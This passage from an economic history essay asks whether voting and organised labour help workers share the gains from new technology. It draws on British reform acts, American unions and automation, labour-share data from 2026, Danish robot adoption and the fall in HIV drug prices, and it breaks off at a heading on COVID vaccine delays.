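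Parts of the British record fit the theory. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform bill, told Parliament in 1831 that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Lord John Russell tried to widen the franchise again in the 1850s, when the country was calm, but the House of Commons was not interested. The Commons agreed to wider voting rights in 1867, after a sharp economic downturn and a riot in Hyde Park.

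Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that, in their model, giving the vote to only some of the excluded achieves nothing if the poor remain a minority of voters, as they did after Parliament's 1832 reform. They suggest adding a middle class to the model to allow for gradual reform. The 1832 act might then have worked by separating middle-class reformers from the workers they could have led, rather than by promising to share wealth with the poor.

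Party rivalry could also explain the reform of 1867. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives helped to defeat a modest Liberal bill in 1866 and then passed a more radical one themselves, which looks like an attempt to win the new voters' gratitude. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the Conservatives lost the next election. The act had also increased the number of voters by 145 percent in the towns, where the party was weak, and by only 45 percent in the counties. This is good evidence that the act was a poor way to win votes, but the Conservatives may still have passed it for that purpose.

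### Riots and the election of 1831

Aidt and Franck's *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015) tests whether fear of revolution helped pass the 1832 Reform Act. Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, farm labourers in much of southern and eastern England burned haystacks, extorted money from farmers and smashed threshing machines. People called these the Swing riots because many threatening letters were signed in the name of the mythical Captain Swing.

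The riots peaked between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. In March 1831 the reform bill survived a Commons vote by 302 to 301, and Grey called an election to get a safer majority. His party, the Whigs, supported reform, as did the few Radicals, while nearly all Tories opposed it, so the election was close to a referendum on reform. Whigs and Radicals won 56.6 percent of English seats, up from 42.9 percent in 1830.

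Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. They compared constituencies that were similar in occupations, control by local patrons and earlier support for the Whigs. Each additional riot within 10 km was associated with an increase of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats that reformers won. Riots 50 to 75 km away made no clear difference. Places that later had riots did not vote differently in 1830, which makes it less likely that they were already turning towards reform.

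Aidt and Franck conclude that the riots explain about half of the reformers' gains, but on their own figures the share seems to be about a third. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, and at 0.47 points per riot, that accounts for about 4.5 points of the 13.7-point rise.

Aidt and Franck also produced a much larger estimate, 2.53 points per riot, by using only the differences in rioting explained by how close a place was by road to Sevenoaks in Kent. The riots began there and spread along the roads, so nearby places had more of them for reasons that probably had little to do with local politics. At that rate the average constituency would have swung by 24 points, far more than it did. In *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* (2024), Saiegh attributes the gap between the two estimates to effects that varied from place to place and did not increase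 by the same amount with each additional riot. He concludes that the evidence does not show that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill or that fear drove people to vote Whig.

It seems reasonable to believe the smaller estimate and ignore the larger one, but even the smaller one doesn't show why people voted Whig. A farmer who had lost a haystack might have done so because he feared revolution, or because he approved of the Whig government that had put the riots down. The rioters gained nothing directly from the act, and farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

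### Votes for the sake of sewers

Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on a threat of revolution. When few people can vote, a politician can win by doing them individual favours. With £1,000 to spend and 100 voters, he can offer each of them £10 worth of jobs or contracts. With 1,000 voters he can offer only £1 each, and he will do better by building a sewer that is worth £2 to each person. Members of the elite who received few favours and lived in the same filthy towns as everyone else could therefore gain from a larger electorate.

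Public spending did move in this direction. Local authorities accounted for over 41 percent of it by 1890 and spent much of their money on water and sewers, according to Chapman, an economist at New York University Abu Dhabi, who cites Lizzeri and Persico. Mortality in Britain fell by almost 20 percent between 1851 and 1900, though this does not prove that sewers caused the fall. Poor voters did not always want sewers, because local taxes paid for them and a family short of food might prefer a lower tax bill.

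The two theories may explain different reforms. Fear better fits the crisis of 1831–32, when riots broke out in several cities after the House of Lords blocked the Reform Bill. The wish for better government fits the later growth in town spending. The difference matters for AI because people who pose no threat should expect little if elites share power only when frightened. They may get more if elites also want things that only a government with broad support will provide.

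### Pay rose before most workers could vote

The long pause in British wage growth ended around 1840, when fewer than one man in five could vote and few voters were wage earners. Allen's figures show how growth changed over the century.

| Period | Growth in output per worker, per year | Growth in real wages, per year | Men who could vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% | About one in nine |
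| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% | About one in six |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% | One in three after 1867, over half after 1884 |

Workers' votes cannot have started this rise. Allen's account of capital catching up with the new technology fits the dates better. More capital per worker added 0.13 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and 0.37 points over the next thirty years. The rate of profit rose from about 10 percent in the late 1700s to more than 20 percent in the mid-1800s, then levelled off, as one would expect once capital was less scarce.

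Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on new kinds of work. They argue that new tasks for people became a central part of industrialisation only when the railway age began in the 1830s, and became widespread only after about 1850. Railways needed drivers, signalmen, booking clerks and people to maintain the track. But railways were also among the largest investments of the century, so they fit Allen's explanation equally well, and the dates don't favour either one.

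Food prices may have mattered too. The Corn Laws kept bread expensive until 1846, and cheap American grain arrived after 1870. Allen treats these as incidental because his model can reproduce the path of wages without them. That is a weak reason, since a model can fit the data and still leave out a real cause. If the end of the Corn Laws did raise real wages, politics played some part in the recovery, but through manufacturers and other middle-class voters who wanted cheap bread for their own reasons.

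Workers' power is a more plausible influence on pay after 1860, when wages grew faster than output. But only about a tenth of workers belonged to unions in the early 1890s, and about a quarter by 1914, so unions could hardly have raised pay across the whole country. A change in the law on leaving a job may have done more to raise it.

### When leaving a job was a crime

Until 1875, a British worker who walked out before the end of a contract could go to prison. Under the Master and Servant Act of 1823, the sentence was up to three months' hard labour. An employer who broke the same contract usually faced only a claim for money. Courts heard about 10,000 cases a year against workers for breaking contracts in the two decades before Parliament abolished the penalty.

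Naidu and Yuchtman's *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (2013) and its web appendix examine who used this law and what happened when it ended. They first looked at the prices of textiles, iron and coal. When the price of coal rose, for example, mine owners wanted more workers and miners could expect better offers elsewhere. If employers were using the courts to stop people from leaving, prosecutions should have risen in coal counties in those years. Prosecutions did rise there, and they also rose in textile and iron counties when the prices of those goods went up.

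After 1875, wages rose more in the counties that had prosecuted the most workers. Wages also began to rise more when local industry boomed. This is some of the best evidence that the law had held wages down. However, Naidu and Yuchtman think that workers bound by the law had accepted lower pay in return for steadier pay, because an employer could keep wages up in a slump if his workers could not leave in a boom. After 1875, workers earned more but were more exposed to bad years.

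The result about prosecutions is less secure than it first appeared. In *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"* (2024), Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues reproduced the original tables, then analysed the data in other ways. The result held up in half of their checks. It weakened when they compared these prosecutions with prosecutions for other offences, and when they allowed for each region having its own good and bad years. The checks concerned the link between demand for labour and prosecutions, and did not test the finding about wages after 1875.

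The politics behind the change fits the argument that votes matter. Many town workers had gained the vote in 1867, and their unions resented the Liberals' law against picketing. The Conservatives won the general election of 1874, and the next year they repealed that law and the criminal penalties for leaving a job. Workers' votes probably helped to bring about the repeal, and pay then rose where the penalties for leaving had been used most. The new law let workers take better offers but did not set wages, so it helped only because employers were making such offers. Market demand and workers' rights are often presented as rival explanations of higher pay, but in this case pay rose because workers had both.

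### Hours, schools and pensions

Politics explains workers' gains in hours, sanitation, safety and injury compensation much better than it explains the first rise in wages. A spinner could not negotiate a ten-hour day for herself, because one engine drove every machine in the mill and everyone had to keep the same hours, and she could not buy a sewer for her street. Parliament required mill owners to fence off dangerous machinery from 1844, and from 1897 it made employers in many dangerous trades compensate injured workers. Competition for labour had not produced these gains in the decades before the laws, though it might eventually have produced some of them.

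Schooling expanded quickly after 1867. Acemoglu and Robinson report that only 40 percent of ten-year-olds were enrolled in school in 1870, when Parliament committed the state to providing places for all. Elementary schooling became free in 1891, and by 1900 enrolment among ten-year-olds had reached 100 percent.

They also credit the wider franchise with reducing inequality, which is harder to accept. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. In the estimates they cite, it rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871 and fell to 0.443 by 1901. They warn that the data are not very reliable, and the fall also seems to have started too early for their explanation. The coefficient had already fallen to 0.55 by 1881, when a child who was ten at the time of the schools act was only 21. Large transfers to the poor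 came even later. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to about 19 percent in 1927, and the first state pensions date from 1908.

Those pensions paid people with low incomes up to five shillings a week from the age of 70, which many manual workers did not reach. The insurance law of 1911 gave most manual workers sick pay and access to a doctor. It also insured about 2.25 million people against unemployment in trades such as building and shipbuilding, where layoffs were common. Workers, employers and the state paid into the scheme.

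People in today's rich democracies already have the vote, so they have reason to expect a shorter wait for reform than British workers had. But some reforms came slowly even after workers could vote. After 1867, when town workers gained the franchise, they waited three years for the schools act, four for the union law, eight for the right to leave a job without risking prison and 41 for a pension. Even eight years would be a long time for someone who had lost a job to AI.

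## American workers under mass production and under computers

British workers were still winning the right to strike when they won the vote, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The United States offers a better test because most adults could already vote when mass-production workers formed unions in the 1930s and 1940s, and nearly all could when computers and industrial robots spread after about 1980. Pay rose about as fast as output in the decades after the Second World War, but typical pay has risen much more slowly than output since about 1980.

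Southern officials kept most Black people in the region from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. This makes the comparison worse for Barak's argument, because Americans shared the gains less equally in the second period even though more of them could vote.

### The law that let unions grow

American workers had tried to organise long before they succeeded. Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, find that the states where unions grew fastest after 1935 had seen more strikes than other states since at least 1914. Most of those early strikes failed.

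In 1935 Congress passed the National Labor Relations Act, usually called the Wagner Act. It gave most private-sector workers a legal right to form unions, bargain as a group and strike, and barred employers from firing people for joining a union. A new federal board could hold an election at a workplace and order the employer to bargain with the union that won. The Supreme Court upheld the act in 1937 by five votes to four. The act did not protect farm workers or domestic servants, many of whom were Black.

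Elections mattered a good deal here. Voters gave the Democrats large majorities in Congress in 1934. In the winter of 1936–37, car workers occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan. The newly elected governor, Frank Murphy, sent troops to keep the peace but refused to use them to evict the strikers. The company recognised the United Auto Workers in February 1937.

During the Second World War, the federal government helped unions grow further. It wanted defence production without strikes, so it let unions enrol workers by default at firms with defence contracts and collect dues straight from their pay. The share of households with a union member roughly doubled between 1941 and 1945 and peaked in the early 1950s. According to an article on the history site Bunk, membership peaked in 1955 at nearly 30 percent.

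The best-known bargain of the period is the five-year contract that General Motors and the United Auto Workers signed in 1950, which Fortune magazine called the Treaty of Detroit. Pay rose with consumer prices, plus 4 cents an hour each year, about 2.5 percent, as the workers' share of rising productivity. After five of these raises, a worker who started on $1.60 an hour would earn an eighth more in real terms. The company also paid for pensions and half the cost of health insurance. In return, the union agreed not to strike over pay during the contract and left decisions about machinery and investment to managers.

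The raise came on a fixed schedule, so a worker got it even if the newest machine had not raised his own marginal productivity. General Motors could afford this because it had few foreign competitors and could pass some of the cost on to car buyers. The company also remained free to automate, and the contract protected its workers' pay much more than it protected the number of jobs.

### How much unions reduced inequality

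Income inequality fell as unions grew and rose as they shrank, but this could be a coincidence. The Census Bureau did not ask about union membership in its regular survey until 1973, when unions were already declining, so Farber and colleagues used opinion polls instead. Gallup often asked from 1937 on whether anyone in the household belonged to a union. The team assembled more than 500 surveys covering about 980,000 households, then added other surveys, the oldest from 1935–36.

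George Gallup wanted his polls to predict elections, so his firm interviewed too few Southerners, especially Black Southerners who could not vote. Interviewers also preferred to work in nicer neighbourhoods. Farber and colleagues corrected for this by reweighting the answers to match the census. Still, the polls may be more accurate than the unions' membership figures. The Congress of Industrial Organizations, one of the two big union federations, privately concluded in 1942 that its official membership count was twice the true number.

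Union households had incomes 10 to 20 percent higher than those of similar non-union households, and this advantage stayed about the same for some eighty years. It was about four percentage points smaller for each extra year of schooling, and for most of the period it was larger for non-white families. Who belonged to unions changed much more. Around 1960, each extra year of schooling made someone about five percentage points less likely to live in a union household, but by about 2000 it made no difference. Mid-century unions therefore reduced inequality partly by raising the incomes of people who would otherwise have been poor.

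Union members might have earned more anyway, if they were better workers in ways that a poll could not record. One survey interviewed the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960, so researchers could compare their incomes when they were in and out of union households. The comparison showed almost the same advantage. However, several studies of workplaces where a union barely won or barely lost an election find little effect on wages. Farber and colleagues reply that workers who expect a union to help them a great deal vote for it by a wide margin. This is reasonable, but it also suggests that someone joining a new union today might not gain the full 10 to 20 percent.

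To measure how unions affected inequality, they first estimated what incomes would have been if nobody had belonged to a union. They gave extra weight to non-union households that resembled union households, until the non-union group matched the whole population in schooling, race and other traits. Inequality was higher in this reweighted group than in the actual population, and the difference is the effect of unions on their own members. This comparison misses any effect on other workers, such as when a non-union employer raises pay to keep a union out. They therefore also compared union membership with inequality nationally over time and across states.

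| Method | Share of the 1936–68 fall in inequality explained by unions | Share of the rise from 1968 to 2014 explained by their decline |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on union households only | 24% | 10% |
| Comparing states over time | 14–17% | 12–15% |
| Comparing years for the whole country | 35% | 21% |

The last method gives the largest estimates but is the least reliable, because many other things changed in the same years. Even the state comparison could be misleading if, for example, an industrial boom both helped unions recruit and raised the pay of the poor.

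Farber and colleagues therefore studied union growth that came from federal policy. Union membership rose more in states where unions gained many members through the Wagner Act's elections and recognition strikes in 1935–38, and in states that received much more defence spending per person in 1940–45, when defence contracts came with help for unions. Taking the two policies together, a ten-percentage-point rise in union membership cut the top tenth's share of income by 6.2 points and raised labour's share by 3.3 points.

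These large effects come from only 47 states in an unusual decade. The evidence from the Wagner Act alone is consistent with no effect on the top tenth's share. The wartime result could also reflect the war itself, since arms factories hired many low-paid people. During the Korean War, mostly the same states got the defence contracts, but the government attached no conditions that favoured unions. Neither union membership nor inequality changed more in those states than elsewhere. Korea was a smaller mobilisation, but this is still fairly good evidence that the rules on unions mattered.

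Part of the reason may be that the unions had organised employers whose pay scales other firms watched. By the end of the war they had contracts with General Motors, Ford, U.S. Steel and AT&T. Few of today's most valuable companies have large unions.

Stronger unions do not seem to have made American states poorer. Farber and colleagues can rule out even a small negative effect of union membership on income per person. In Allen's account of Britain, by contrast, higher pay in 1820 would have come out of the profits that financed growth. By 1950 American companies could apparently pay workers a larger share and still keep investing.

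### Schooling, war and scarce workers

On these estimates, most of the mid-century fall in inequality had causes other than unions. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz emphasise schooling in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008). High schools and then colleges turned out educated workers faster than employers' demand for them grew, which held down the extra pay a degree brought. Farber and colleagues confirm that schooling mattered, but still find an effect of unions after accounting for it. Goldin and Katz themselves wrote that the equalisation of the 1940s "went far beyond what can be accounted for by market forces alone".

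Thomas Piketty, the French economist of inequality, gives more weight to the wars and the Depression, which destroyed fortunes, and to the taxes that followed. The top rate of American income tax was above 90 percent for most of the 1950s. Unions campaigned for high top rates and for minimum wages, so their influence is hard to separate from the effects of these policies. Employers also had fewer workers to choose from, because Congress had sharply restricted immigration in 1924 and the Depression had cut the birth rate.

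Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the nature of the technology also mattered. Mass production replaced craftsmen, but it also required machine operators, inspectors, repairmen and many clerks, and people without much education could learn these jobs quickly. If General Motors had been able to run its plants with a tenth of the workers, the Flint strikers would have had less bargaining power, regardless of the law.

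### What automation did to wages after 1980

Computers took over much routine office work, and robots took over welding and painting in car plants. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) estimate how much this automation contributed to changes in relative wages. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and country of birth, and followed each group's wages from 1980 to 2016.

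Each group gets a score for the work it lost to machines. The score depends on how much of its pay the group earned in each industry, how likely its members were to do routine jobs there, and how far automation cut labour's share of that industry's income. Suppose automation cut labour's share only in car-making, by 25 percent. A group that earned 40 percent of its pay in car-making and whose members there were twice as likely as the average car worker to do routine jobs would score 0.4 × 2 × 25, or 20 percent. A group that earned 10 percent of its pay there and whose members were half as likely to do routine jobs would score 0.1 × 0.5 × 25, or just over 1 percent.

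Groups with high scores had much slower wage growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that this slower growth accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the American wage structure over four decades. The relationship holds when they account for the decline of unions and the market power of firms. Some groups' wages also fell in real terms. Men who had not finished high school earned about 15 percent less, adjusted for inflation, at the end of the period than in 1980.

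This 50 to 70 percent can't be compared directly with the 10 to 21 percent that Farber and colleagues attribute to shrinking unions, so the larger figure doesn't show that automation mattered more. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain why some groups of workers gained relative to others. Farber and colleagues explain the spread of household incomes, which also depends on profits, on who marries whom and on how pay varies within a group. Automation and the decline of unions also affected each other. Factory workers made up nearly half of all union members in the 1950s and make up less than a tenth now, partly because machines and foreign competitors replaced them.

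Imports are the other common explanation for the loss of factory work. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) attributes about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to competition from China. Autor, Dorn and colleagues argue in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020) that labour's share of income fell mainly because sales moved to very productive companies that spend little of their revenue on pay. Changes in how the typical company divided its income mattered much less. If that is right, workers as a group could receive a smaller share of income without any employer cutting anyone's pay.

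### Whether typical pay fell behind

The most widely quoted figures on pay and productivity come from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank with links to unions. It compares output per hour with the hourly pay and benefits of the roughly 80 percent of private-sector workers who are not managers or supervisors.

| Period | Growth in productivity | Growth in typical pay | Productivity, per year | Typical pay, per year |
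|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1979 | 118% | 108% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 1979–2020 | 62% | 18% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

Productivity grew half as fast in the second period, so typical pay would have grown more slowly even if it had kept pace with productivity. Economists argue about the additional gap between pay and productivity.

Some of the gap between pay and productivity growth comes from the choice of price index, as in the dispute over British wages. Computers and machinery have become much cheaper while rent and health care have not, so American product wages have grown faster than consumption wages. Martin Feldstein used product wages in *Did Wages Reflect Growth in Productivity?* (2008) and found that pay and benefits rose 1.7 percent a year between 1970 and 2006, against 1.9 percent for productivity. Among consumer price indices, choosing one that rises 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly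 adds about 13 percent to measured real pay over forty years.

Feldstein tested whether employers paid workers as a whole roughly what their output justified. His average includes chief executives and surgeons, so it shows little about a typical worker's pay. *Understanding the Historic Divergence Between Productivity and a Typical Worker's Pay* (2015), by Bivens and Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute, attributes more than two-thirds of the gap that opened between 1973 and 2014 to rising inequality, mostly among workers, and the rest to the difference in prices. The usual chart therefore overstates the gap, but most of it remains after accounting for prices.

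Stansbury and Summers ask whether higher productivity still raises typical workers' pay, which is a more useful question for thinking about AI. In *Productivity and Pay: Is the Link Broken?* (2017), they compare years of faster and slower growth since 1973. An extra percentage point of productivity growth went with 0.7 to 1 point more growth in the median worker's pay, while other factors held typical pay down. This is encouraging for Barak, although new technology in those decades still left most tasks to people.

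Taxes and benefits narrowed the gap, but economists disagree about how much. Piketty, Saez and Zucman, in *Distributional National Accounts* (2018), find that average national income per adult rose 60 percent between 1980 and 2014. The poorer half's average income stayed at about $16,000 before taxes and benefits but rose 21 percent after them, largely because the government spent more on their health care. Auten and Splinter, in *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024), also use tax data but conclude that the top 1 percent's share of income after taxes has hardly changed since the 1960s. Much of the disagreement is about who receives the income that nobody reports to the tax authorities, which is hard to measure. Even on the more pessimistic estimate, poorer voters gained income through government that the labour market did not give them, and their percentage gain was about a third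 of the average.

### The figures for 2026

The share of American employees who belong to a union fell from 20.1 percent in 1983 to 10.0 percent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). The 2025 rate was 5.9 percent in the private sector and 32.9 percent in the public sector, and government employees now make up half of all members. Membership was lowest in some of the industries where people do the kind of work that AI does best: 0.8 percent in finance, 1.2 percent in insurance, and 1.3 percent in professional and technical services. Car workers facing new machines in 1950 were represented by the country's most powerful union, while very few accountants or programmers today have a union.

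Labour's share of income is at a record low. In businesses outside farming, it fell from a peak of 66.2 percent in late 1960 to 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It fell again in the second quarter, to 52.8 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). If workers still received 66.2 percent of the same output, their total pay would be about a quarter higher.

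Other measures give different levels. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports the Commerce Department's figure, which divides employees' pay and benefits by the income of the whole economy and leaves out what the self-employed earn. On that measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits reached a record share in the same quarter. Cowen's 60 percent also counts pay in company stock. Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) makes the fall look sudden by comparing 52.8 percent with 63.9 percent in early 2000, but the older number comes from a 2017 article, and the bureau has revised its data since then. The official measures clearly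 show a fall, but its exact size is uncertain.

Real pay has stalled as well. Hourly pay and benefits, after inflation, rose 1.3 percent over the year to the end of 2025 but fell 0.1 percent over the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Productivity kept growing, by 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In that quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent while labour costs per unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Together, those rates imply that hourly pay was rising at about 2.9 percent a year before inflation.

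The timing gives only weak support for blaming AI for the fall in labour's share, most of which came before 2020. Productivity has grown by 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019, the same as its average since 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). AI may be contributing to the latest drop, but labour's share has reached a record low without a productivity boom.

### Whether votes turn into policy

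American voters could have responded to all this by electing people who would tax and spend more, or make it easier to join a union. The best-known attempt to find out why they mostly did not get such policies is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Gilens and Page. They collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002 that asked whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and recorded which major interest groups were for or against the change. Then they checked whether the government made the change within four years.

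Middle-income support for a policy, taken alone, predicts its adoption quite well. But when Gilens and Page put middle-income opinion, richer people's opinion and interest groups into one model, the weight on middle-income opinion dropped from 0.64 to 0.03, while richer people's opinion had a weight of 0.76 and interest groups 0.56. They concluded that average citizens have almost no independent influence. Newspapers went too far in reporting this as proof that America was an oligarchy. The "economic elite" in the data includes a fair number of married schoolteachers, since a household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012.

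The main reply is that the middle class and the rich usually want the same thing. Their opinions have a correlation of 0.78, which makes it difficult to separate their influence statistically. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) re-examined the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich had only a slight advantage, getting the outcome they wanted 53 percent of the time to the middle class's 47 percent. But this count gives a minor regulation the same weight as the top tax rate, so it could miss influence on the few decisions that matter most for incomes.

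In *Not Just Money* (2021), Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer find that German policy also follows the opinions of better-off groups more closely than those of poorer groups, although German parties depend much less on private donations than American parties do, and Germany redistributes far more. A tilt towards the well-off therefore cannot fully explain American inequality. Ordinary people can do reasonably well under a government that responds less to their opinions if the better-off support a generous welfare state or have long lived with one.

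A less disputed finding in Gilens and Page's data, which seems more relevant to AI, is that even when 80 percent of the public supported a change, the government made it only about 43 percent of the time. A minority can block a bill at many points in the American lawmaking process, including the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 of 100 votes. New technology can change who gets what without a new law, so people who want to share the gains have to pass a bill that their opponents need only block. The federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 an hour from 2009 into the 2020s, even though inflation reduced what it bought and polls showed majorities for raising it.

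Voters also did not always support policies that would have strengthened workers' bargaining power. Farber and colleagues note that by 1945 people told Gallup that labour had gained more than its fair share from the war. In 1947 Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act over President Truman's veto, restricting strikes and allowing states to ban contracts that required workers to pay union dues. In 1981 Ronald Reagan cut the top rate of income tax and dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, and in 1984 he carried 49 states. People vote on inflation, crime, religion and war as well as wages. Barak's argument holds only if a majority has power over the gains from AI and makes them a priority, and American voters since 1980 have often had other priorities.

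### The same robots in Denmark

Danish workers kept both their votes and their unions, to which about two-thirds of employees belong. Danish factories adopted the same kinds of industrial robots as American factories. Humlum (2019), in *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, linked records of Danish firms, their robots and their workers. Firms that bought robots expanded, laid off production workers and hired technicians and engineers. In his model of the whole economy, robots raised average real wages by 0.8 percent but lowered the real wages of production workers in manufacturing by about 6 percent. Older production workers lost the most because younger ones could train for the technical jobs.

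In the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in *Robots and Jobs* (2020) that one more robot per thousand workers cut wages by about 0.4 percent and the share of adults in work by 0.2 percentage points. The American and Danish studies measure different things, so their results can't be used to judge which country's factory workers lost more, but Danish unions did not prevent the loss in Denmark.

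The larger difference is in what happened to people afterwards. Danes who have joined an unemployment fund can draw up to 90 percent of their previous pay for as long as two years. Payments are capped, so low earners can replace a larger share of their pay than high earners. Many of these funds grew out of unions. The government also pays for retraining. After taxes and benefits, Denmark's Gini coefficient is about 0.28, compared with about 0.39 in the United States. Denmark had most of this system in place before the robots arrived, so welders who lost their jobs did not have to wait for parliament to act.

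## How HIV medicines reached poor countries, and why COVID vaccines came late

In the late 1990s, a Malawian with HIV could not afford the drugs that could have kept her alive. She also had no vote in the United States or Europe, where companies owned those drugs, whereas a Danish welder who lost his job to a robot could vote for the parliament that set his benefits. Tens of millions of people in poor countries now take HIV drugs, but millions died before the drugs arrived. COVID vaccines reached poor countries within months, but in quantities too small to protect most people through the worst of the pandemic.

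### From $10,000 a year to $350

In 1996 researchers reported at a conference in Vancouver that combinations of antiretroviral drugs, which stop HIV from multiplying, could turn a fatal infection into a chronic illness. The drugs cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year. Output per person in developing countries ranged from $140 to $6,190 a year, according to a statement by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) published by Scoop. Companies charged similar prices everywhere because they worried that cheap sales in poor countries would undercut their sales in rich ones. *Access to Drugs for Treatment of Noncommunicable Diseases* notes that, relative to income, the drugs cost more in South Africa in 1998 than in Sweden or the United States. *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011) reports that only about one in a thousand Africans with HIV had treatment in 2000.

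South Africa passed a law in 1997 to make cheap medicines easier to get. Early the next year, 41 drug companies and their trade body sued the government. They argued that the law violated the constitution and TRIPS, a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement that requires member countries to grant 20-year patents on medicines. The Treatment Action Campaign, a South African group led by people with HIV, helped organise a march for treatment at the 2000 AIDS conference in Durban and then intervened in the case. Protests spread abroad, and the companies dropped the lawsuit in April 2001.

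Two months earlier, the Indian manufacturer Cipla had offered to sell a three-drug combination to Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year, just under a dollar a day, and to governments for $600. Perez-Casas, Mace and colleagues (2001) tracked the combination's price in *Accessing ARVs* as Indian companies entered the market. Dawn's *Cost of Aids drug slashed in India* (2003) reports a later price cut by Cipla. Waning, Diedrichsen and Moon (2010) calculated in *A lifeline to treatment* what buyers with donor funding paid in 2008.

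| Date | Seller | Price per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000 | Brand companies | $10,439 |
| February 2001 | Cipla, to MSF | $350 |
| August 2001 | Brand companies, discounted for poor countries | $712 |
| August 2001 | Ranbaxy, another Indian company | $287–295 |
| December 2003 | Cipla, all three drugs in one pill | $140 |
| 2008 | Indian companies, median price | $74 |

In November 2001 WTO members adopted the Doha Declaration, which confirmed that governments could interpret TRIPS in ways that protect public health. They could, for example, issue a compulsory licence, which lets another company make a patented drug if it pays the patent holder. Canada had issued 613 of these licences between 1969 and 1992, but poorer countries feared trade retaliation if they did the same.

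Rich countries then began paying for treatment on a large scale, mainly through the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which started work in 2002, and PEPFAR, the American programme that President George W. Bush launched in 2003. Worldwide, 7.6 million people were on treatment in 2010 and 32.1 million at the end of 2025, according to *Global HIV & AIDS statistics* (2026) from UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme. Annual AIDS-related deaths fell from 2.1 million in 2004 to about 570,000 in 2025.

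### What made the difference

The combination of HIV drugs cost more than $10,000 in 2000. Manufacturing costs cannot explain that price, because Indian companies could sell the combination for under $300 in 2001. Patients benefited from low manufacturing costs only once more than one company was selling the drugs.

Competition did most to lower the price. Brand companies had announced discounts in May 2000, before Cipla's offer, but they negotiated country by country, and their lowest public price for the combination in early 2001 was still about $1,000. The price kept falling as the number of Indian suppliers grew from four in 2003 to ten in 2008. By then brand companies were asking poor countries for 4.5 to 7.7 times as much as Indian companies were. Other things could also bring a price down. In 2001 the American company Abbott offered African countries ritonavir, another HIV drug, for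 $650 a year, while the Indian company Hetero asked for $3,504.

Indian companies could compete because India did not grant patents on medicines themselves between 1970 and 2005. They could also combine three drugs in one pill even though a different Western company controlled each drug. In rich countries, nobody sold a three-drug HIV pill that combined different companies' drugs until 2006. Brazil started granting drug patents in 1996. It made cheap copies of unpatented drugs for its national treatment programme, but at one point three patented drugs, out of 17 in the programme, took up 75 percent of its drug budget.

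Indian companies were already selling the combination for about 97 percent less than it cost in the United States before the Doha Declaration, so the declaration does not explain the first fall in price. It probably did more to make governments willing to buy. 'T Hoen and her co-authors count more than 60 low- and middle-income countries that have since bought generic versions of patented medicines on a large scale.

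It is hard to say how much organised patients achieved on their own, because they pressed companies, governments and donors at once. Before 1999 hardly anyone except patent lawyers discussed compulsory licences. Like the British mill workers who won shorter hours from a Parliament they could not elect, African patients needed allies. Students and researchers at Yale University, which held the patent on one of the three drugs in Cipla's combination, pushed the university to renegotiate its licence with Bristol Myers Squibb. The patent had kept the generic version of the drug out of South Africa, and the brand version had cost 34 times as much.

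Without foreign money, most patients would still have gone untreated. Even $350 was more than twice the annual output per person in the poorest countries. Waning and colleagues recorded less than $1 million of donor-funded purchases from Indian companies in 2003 and $301 million in 2008, though some of the increase reflects better reporting. PEPFAR, the American HIV program, mostly bought brand-name drugs at first. Generics rose from 15 percent of its HIV drug purchases in 2005 to 89 percent in 2008, which saved an estimated $323 million over four years.

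### The delay, and what it cost

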